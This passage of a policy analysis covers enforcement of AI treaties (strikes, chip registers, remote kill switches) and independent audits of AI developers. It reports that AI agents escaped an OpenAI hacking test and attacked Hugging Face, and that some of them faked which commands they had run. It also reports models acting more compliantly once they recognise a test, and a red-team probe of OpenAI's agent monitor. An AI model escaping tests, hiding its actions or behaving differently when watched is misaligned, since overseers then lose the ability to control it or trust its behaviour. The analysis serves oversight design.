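Article XII, which is nearly the same in both drafts, allows "Protective Actions". If a government has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to do so, it may sabotage the work with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building. It should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in an emergency. It must publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

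The attacking government decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. It can also collect that evidence with its own satellites, choose a response and carry it out, so one country can control every step. The council reviews the attack only afterwards. In MIRI's version, an attacker that sits on the council would have to agree to any ruling against itself.

The inspectorate has a role in ending an attack, which must stop "without delay" if the agency, or in MIRI's version the coalition, certifies that the dangerous work has ceased. The attack must also stop if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Since a government that wants to stop bombing can do so without a certificate, the certificate matters when the attacker would rather continue.

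The certificate ties the inspectorate to the use of force, because refusing to issue it could prolong the bombing. The attacker would press the inspectors to wait, and the target would press them to hurry. But the certificate also gives them the power to end an attack, whereas no report by Hans Blix could have called off the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On balance, it seems worth having, because a state is more likely to give up a forbidden project if it knows that doing so will end the attack.

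But it would work badly as drafted. Inspections usually stop when bombing starts, as the IAEA's did in Iran in 2025, and inspectors cannot certify a site they cannot reach. Once the target offers access, the attacker should have to stop for long enough to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues also do not specify which part of the coalition issues the certificate. If it is the technical body, the United States could veto a certificate that would end its own attack. The inspectors' task should be as factual as possible, such as reporting whether the chips are running, and no government should be able to veto their report.

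The chip register may tie inspection to force more closely than the certificate does. Every member must submit the location, type and number of its chips and update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues write approvingly that consolidated assets "are easier to surveil and disable if necessary". They cite Operation Desert Fox as a precedent for Protective Actions, although UNSCOM's files on Iraqi buildings reportedly helped pilots find their targets in that operation. Any major power can already find the largest data centres by satellite, so the register would mostly add the smaller ones. Inspectors who walked through those would also learn where the electricity supply enters the building.

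China is very unlikely to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre as a measured action that deserves no reply. Protective Actions are therefore mainly a threat to weaker countries. If one of the two council members broke the agreement, the other's real sanction would be to abandon it, much as it was under the INF Treaty.

### Proposals that leave the penalty to others

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's agreement, and deliberately leaves out institutions and penalties. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and four include switches that can disable chips. The proposals offer more for monitoring known facilities than for finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

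Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified housed only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. To find smaller sites, an inspectorate would depend more on sales records and on people willing to talk. The experience of pilots and NASA suggests that fewer people would talk to a body that could punish them or their employer.

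Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre propose a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would constantly monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. They want anomalies to start inspections automatically because they think governments avoid accusing a state with a powerful patron. An anomaly would not trigger a penalty, and they don't work out who would decide on one after an inspection.

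An inspectorate for AI computing facilities would have trouble competing for engineers. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspectorate that pays civil-service salaries will be tempted to borrow engineers from governments or AI companies, repeating UNSCOM's mistake. It would probably be better to pay a few dozen people very well.

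Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes setting the penalty in advance. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would not need to control customs itself. But the threat works only on countries that buy their chips abroad, so it would have little effect on the United States, and its effect on China would shrink each year if China's own chip industry keeps growing.

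| Step | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and national intelligence | The agency's inspectors, with tips from states | A monitoring network and on-site inspectors | National regulators and the agency |
| Assess it | The technical body, and each great power for itself | The agency's staff | The inspectorate | The agency |
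| Make the finding | The United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15, by majority | Left open | The agency, by granting or refusing a certificate |
| Decide on a response | The same council, or any member alone under Article XII | The same council, or any member alone under Article XII | Left open | Agreed in advance |
| Carry it out | Member states, and possibly a remote switch | Member states | Left open | Countries that export chips |

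### A switch inside the chip

MIRI's draft lists "remote deactivation capabilities" among the ways to verify how chips are used. The council could use them to disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", which would make a tool for measurement into a means of enforcement. The matching list in the book's treaty includes devices on the chip but does not mention switching the chip off.

Baker and colleagues describe one way to build such a device. The chip keeps a signed record of its work and runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. The inspecting side reads the record and renews the licence if the work was legal. If the inspecting side refuses or does nothing, the chip slows down until it is almost useless.

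Chip licences that must be renewed also work in places where inspectors cannot go. A company could hide a thousand licensed chips in a cellar, but it could not use them for long without a renewal. Ordinary inspection is weakest at hidden sites, so this is the best argument for combining inspection and enforcement. The method would take years to apply because the millions of chips already in use have no such lock. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure versions, and hope that owners could refit existing chips in another year or two.

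Much then depends on who holds the keys and what happens when nobody uses them. Suppose Washington and Beijing have one key each. If switching a chip off requires both keys, each government can protect its own chips forever by withholding its key. If keeping a chip running requires both, each can shut down the other's industry by doing nothing, much as inaction restored the sanctions under snapback. MIRI's council, which decides by consensus, would have the first problem, and the licensing scheme for all new chips that MIRI also mentions would have the second.

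More key holders would help. If any three of five could renew a licence, no single government could shut a site down, and an accused state that held one key would need two allies to keep its chips running. The five would have to be fairly independent of each other, which would be hard for governments that depend on American or Chinese chips.

Baker and colleagues also suggest separating inspection from enforcement within the hardware. The inspected country's own machines would issue the licences, while the inspectors monitored every request. The inspectors would learn of any chip that requested a licence, even one at a hidden site, but could not stop it from running. A country that fears sabotage might accept this much more readily than a system that lets foreigners switch off its chips.

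That fear is reasonable, because a switch that inspectors can operate is also a target for hackers. Baker and colleagues report that one student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One precaution is to keep monitoring devices off the internet, so that nobody can send a command to thousands of them at once.

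An ordinary circuit breaker avoids most of these problems. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once all the chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. An inspector can see whether a breaker is open, and the owner can close it again after the dispute ends. A breaker doesn't help with hidden sites, but it requires no new technology.

### One alarm, two timetables

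To compare the designs, suppose the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical data centre are H100s and the company has secretly started a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the two drafts. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran efficiently. At the same rate, 20,000 would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

This time the site has permanent power sensors, and the alarm goes off after seven nights without a dip in load, when the run is 12% complete. The deadlines of 24 hours for access and 36 hours for a first reply come from the two drafts, and the other times are guesses.

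| Time after the alarm | Separate design | Merged design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Software alerts the inspectorate, the company and the host government | The chips lose their licences and stop |
| 24 hours | Inspectors enter and copy the records | Inspectors enter a silent building and copy the records |
| 36 hours | The company says a customer is modelling the climate | The company says the same and demands its chips back |
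| Day 5 | A re-run on the trusted cluster does not match | The re-run does not match, and the chips stay off |
| Day 6 | The inspectorate sends its report to the board | The inspectorate confirms its own decision |
| Day 8 | The board finds a violation and orders the site to stop | No further step |
| Day 10 | The host government cuts the power, and exporters hold back new chips | The chips have been off for ten days |
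| Hidden run completed | 29% | 12% |

The separate design is slower, but it still stops the run before a third of the work is done. This is possible only because access is automatic and the board meets within two days; a board that met quarterly would probably act too late.

The sensitivity of the alarm matters more than the choice of design. If the alarm had required seven weeks of flat load to trigger, as in the first version of this scenario, the run would already have been 84% complete. The separate design would have stopped it on about the day it finished. The merged design would have interrupted it near the end, leaving the company with a partly trained model that might still be dangerous.

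If the company was telling the truth about the climate model, it loses some staff time and the use of a few chips during the re-run in the separate design, but the use of all 20,000 chips for five days in the merged design. At $2 per chip per hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, those five days come to about $4.8 million. The company's customers also lose their chatbot, which could cost more.

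A five-day stop would cost a site of this size about $4.8 million, less than 1% of the roughly $600 million cost of its chips. In the earlier example with 200 data centres and two violators, the system raised about ten false alarms. If each one stopped a site of this size for five days, the total loss would be about $48 million. The parties to an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe could afford to compensate the owners.

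The merged design gives inspectors a reason to find a violation, which is a worse problem than its cost. They examine the evidence only after publicly shutting down a company, so if the re-run is ambiguous, they may be tempted to justify the shutdown rather than admit a costly mistake. A fund that compensated owners for false alarms would add to that temptation unless someone else decided who gets paid.

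A faulty update or a stolen key might also disable every licensed chip in a country, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. If such a failure stopped all 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the lost chip time alone would be worth nearly $1 billion a day at the same price. If two governments were already close to war, the one whose chips stopped working would be unlikely to assume it was an accident.

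### Is AI too fast for referral?

The figures in MIRI's draft strongly support acting at once. If 16 chips need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 20,000 chips need about 14 hours. The company could break the rule and finish before the 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors. In a larger data centre with 200,000 H100s, even the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than six days, so an alarm that waited for seven flat nights would come too late under either design.

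The limits also become less effective over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years without new restrictions on research, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what would take about 80 times as much computing today. If a treaty body needed a year to revise a limit, the new limit would already be out of date when it took effect.

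Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limit low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. They believe that a model trained with that much compute and today's methods is not dangerous, so exceeding the limit is a warning sign rather than a disaster. The margin between the limit and real danger gives governments time to respond, and they can gain more time by lowering the limit or by restricting how fast the chips in one building can exchange data. Both measures also hold back harmless work.

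Faster decisions help only if detection is also fast. An instant penalty saves very little time if inspectors check a site's declarations once a month. Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations ten times as often costs roughly ten times as much, and that detecting a violation a few hours sooner is worth little if governments then need days to talk.

The argument from speed applies mainly to stopping a training run, since a fine or an export ban will work just as well three weeks later. Such penalties are still needed, because a cheat whose run is merely stopped is no worse off than if he had never tried, and Fred Iklé warned that this would not deter him. The inspectorate could therefore have the power to pause a site briefly, while a separate board makes every decision about penalties.

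Both drafts contain a model for this. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A pause could work the same way, with a shorter time limit. Inspectors would open the breaker at a large site when the sensors and a second, different kind of evidence both indicated a forbidden run. The power would come back after, say, five days unless the board voted to keep it off. Baker and colleagues include a precautionary pause among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence, but only for extreme cases, after requests for clarification and closer investigation.

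A pause of this kind is still a small power to punish, because the company loses money before anyone has found it guilty. It will also make some companies and governments less willing to admit inspectors. The pause is probably worth these drawbacks for the largest clusters. A cluster of a few hundred chips would need weeks to cross even the low limit, so the ordinary route through a board is fast enough and the pause is not justified.

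Such an arrangement would be going wrong if the board kept extending pauses without reaching a finding, or if a government withheld licences during a trade dispute. It would also be a bad sign if years passed without either the United States or China agreeing to a challenge inspection on its own soil. Operators would have reason to worry if inspectors sent to count chips started asking about the fences and backup generators.

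## Designing audits of AI developers and their models

Power sensors and chip counts can expose a forbidden training run, but they reveal little about what the finished model can do or whether its developer can keep it under control. Checking those things requires testing the model and examining how the company works. By late 2026, governments had set up or proposed several ways of doing this, and two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

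### Who tests, who judges and who punishes

Britain's AI Security Institute employs testers but has no regulatory powers, so it depends on developers to give it access. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got the model to give "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes could publish that result but could not order Anthropic to fix the problem.

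The European Union's AI Act gives most of the powers to one body, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers are not enough, or a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to help and ask for access to the source code.
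3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself punishable.

For a company with sales of $40 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. At the start of the process, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has no stake in the penalty, but the Commission doesn't have to act on its alert.

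American states have looked more to private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. The reliability of these audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditors. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, but they were unreliable while the polluters picked and paid their auditors.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct.

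The White House accord of September 2026 is the least demanding of these arrangements. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

| Arrangement | Who tests or audits | Who finds a breach | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, with the developer's consent | Nobody | Nobody |
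| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers with a state licence | The certifiers, who can refuse a certificate | Courts, if somebody sues |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | No public body | Nobody |

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

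In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

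OpenAI chose the period the auditors could study, 26 June to 13 July. On 29 July, OpenAI and the auditors agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair scientific question, but a "yes" would also shift some of the blame away from the company.

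The investigators first had two days on site. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or run their own searches of OpenAI's systems. For most of the investigation they had only about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted these gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search.

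The investigators then searched for the transcripts behind 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another, to check how much was still missing. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also say the later visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. An inspectorate that accepts the inspected party's first selection of evidence may therefore miss a good deal, even when that party is helpful.

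The report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

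METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. METR could probably have paid for this itself, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A smaller auditor could not have, so it would have depended for its tools on the company it was investigating.

The agreement also left out most of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The agreement also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards in training, which had been going on since May. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains no finding on whether OpenAI was negligent or broke any law.

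METR had asked for more in a proposal it published the day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted a law to compel the kind of access that American air crash investigators have after serious AI incidents.

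### What the authorities did

American states acted before the outside investigators published their report on 26 August. Early that month, several of them wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it was in control. Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that on 24 August Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law.

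California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this accusation in court. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded some questions, including whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating the AI industry as well, though not only because of this breach.

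Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models had taken effect only in August.

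It isn't clear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the exemption covers the incidents, while a Commission official argued that the Act could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people saying that the Commission planned formal proceedings and might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

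The EU's regulator could in principle ask about everything that the terms of METR's investigation excluded. But if the exemption covers the tests, the regulator may have no legal basis for a penalty, and METR's voluntary investigation will have made more information public than the regulator's compulsory one.

### Consent and guarded answers

Testers who need a developer's consent have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors rarely admit this, and the admission is evidence that dependence on consent can affect a report.

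METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to internal models and then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The companies might have refused to take part without this right of approval, so the public probably learned more than it would have otherwise.

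There is no good public evidence in AI for the opposite effect, that developers answer more guardedly when the questioner can fine them. The AI Office has had its powers for only a few months, and the companies' replies to it are confidential. Its complaint about the documents they volunteered is also inconclusive. The companies may have said little because nobody was forcing them to say more, or because their lawyers were already worried about fines. A useful test would be to compare what one company told METR and the AI Office about the same incident, if both ever publish enough to allow it.

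A powerless tester may also get guarded answers because staff fear their employer. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. His account is partial, but staff could become more careful without being sure he was right.

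### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. The two companies have since interpreted the commitment quite differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control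 over what evaluators could publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Apollo Research have published some of their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Much the same as internal risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
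| Talking to staff | Staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague | With researchers OpenAI has approved | With approved staff; otherwise the team must involve OpenAI first |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can request redactions, and the team may not publish results on internal-only models | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |

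Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right "meta-transparency". Readers can judge a report better if they know what access was refused, but they still can't see what was withheld.

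In one of the other two pilots, METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In the other, Goodfire will help to find and fix faults during training. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so it will work partly as a consultant.

Critics soon compared the pilots with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this objection. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had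 promised. In a copy of that article on HeadTopics, the researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, and it shows that the accord requires little.

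#### Who appoints and pays them

Each company chooses its own evaluators, but most of the funding comes from other sources. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI does provide it with computing, equipment and desks. METR's standard policy is similar.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Some of the signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but the Gujarat trial gives them good grounds for concern.

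Refusing a company's fees removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. The evaluator's reputation and its ability to attract staff and donations may also depend on access to the most advanced models, which the company can withdraw.

#### Whether they can raise an alarm

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which a regulator could then read, and can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is there by invitation. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval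 to publish.

At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. If Transluce found that an internal-only model tries to deceive its developers, it could tell the committee but could not publish the result, and its published terms do not mention a regulator. The model could do harm even without being released, because it might already be helping to write OpenAI's code.

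*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the public is already exposed to the danger, so it should have a fixed limit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, declarations of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

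#### What they had produced by the end of November

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed such reports before it had employee-like access, so these reviews can't be credited to the new arrangement. One METR employee and one from Redwood also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. The Transluce pilot had not yet begun, so it is too early to say whether working inside OpenAI leads to better reports.

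### Why a test score makes a poor verdict

Two competent teams that test the same model may get different results, whereas two inspectors who count the same 20,000 chips should get nearly the same number. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the model did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, but in some cases outperformed them once the testers gave it specialist software. METR said that more effort would probably have produced higher scores for o3.

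Suppose a law bans the release of any model that can carry out a certain cyberattack, and a model succeeds in 4% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a tester who tries ten times has about a one in three chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one who tries fifty times has an 87% chance. The developer's tester and the regulator's could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either cheating.

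Auditors can reach a compliance finding much more easily when testers get a model to carry out an attack than when they fail. A success shows that the model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon or lacked the right tools. Edward Ifft's warning to treaty inspectorates about certifying compliance applies here too.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem that does not arise when inspecting chips. Anthropic reported that its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13% of automated test scenarios, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. Models that recognise a test tend to follow the rules more strictly, so a good score may be weak evidence of how they behave with real users.

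Records of real behaviour avoid that problem, but they may not be reliable either. In the Hugging Face case, some agents learned to make it look as though they had run a different command. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed better disguised cases. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A company appealing against a fine would attack this kind of evidence first.

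Some risk assessments depend on judgment from the start. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's assessment of how far one of its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It notes that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and calls for outside verification. An outside expert might well judge the same evidence differently, but that would not prove that Anthropic had broken a rule.

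Regulators could reduce these problems by fixing in advance the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. But developers could then train their models to pass that test, so some tests would have to stay secret or change often.

Duties about conduct are easier to enforce because a regulator can establish, about as certainly as it can count chips, that a company skipped a required test, reported an incident three weeks late or refused access. But a company can do all the paperwork correctly and still release a dangerous model. A sensible law would fine companies for failures of conduct and use uncertain test results mainly to order further tests, or a temporary pause if the possible harm is severe.

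### One regulator or separate auditors

A single strong regulator can choose what to investigate, whereas OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the company's safeguards and earlier incidents, and no law let METR insist on examining them. A regulator can also return after a critical report, even if the company disliked it. Because the same authority collects the evidence and imposes the fine, a finding cannot get lost between separate bodies.

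But the EU's regulator may be unable to punish incidents that happened during research. Bloomberg also notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A regulator that has to consider a trade dispute may not act on every sound finding. It might also be slow to admit that it had accepted inadequate safeguards, which is one reason the United States keeps air crash investigators separate from the aviation regulator. The Court of Justice can independently review fines, but it cannot correct a decision not to investigate.

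Separate auditors can criticise both the company and the regulator. There can also be several of them, which is especially useful in AI audits because test results depend so much on method. A second team with different tools may find what the first missed. Some researchers who would never join a regulator might work for a nonprofit auditor, and company staff might talk to them more freely.

So far, auditors have worked on terms that AI companies could refuse. There are also few auditors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could lose much of its access to the most advanced models if it fell out with either. More auditors would help only if developers could not choose the friendliest one. Even an excellent report may have no consequences if nobody has a duty to respond to it.

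The two designs can be combined. Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so the Commission could assign outside evaluators to developers without waiting for an invitation or a new law. The evaluators could have a legal right of access, be paid from a compulsory levy on developers, and publish their findings under fixed rules on redaction. They would have to report serious dangers to the regulator immediately, and only the regulator could impose fines.

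Developers would know, however, that anything the evaluators saw might reach an authority that can punish them. They might then share only what the law requires, whereas METR's best evidence in the Hugging Face case came from an additional dataset that OpenAI chose to share. A compromise would be to send the regulator the findings and the evidence for them, but keep the names of staff who reported honest mistakes confidential. This would be worth trying with one or two developers before applying it to all of them.

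Outsiders could see some signs of failure, such as agreements that keep leaving out the company's own conduct, or assessors who report refused requests year after year without any change. Scores that cluster just below a legal threshold would be as suspicious as Gujarat's pollution readings. Inside a company, evaluators should worry if staff suddenly stop contacting them. A regulator should worry if a long series of information requests never leads it to find a breach or close the case.
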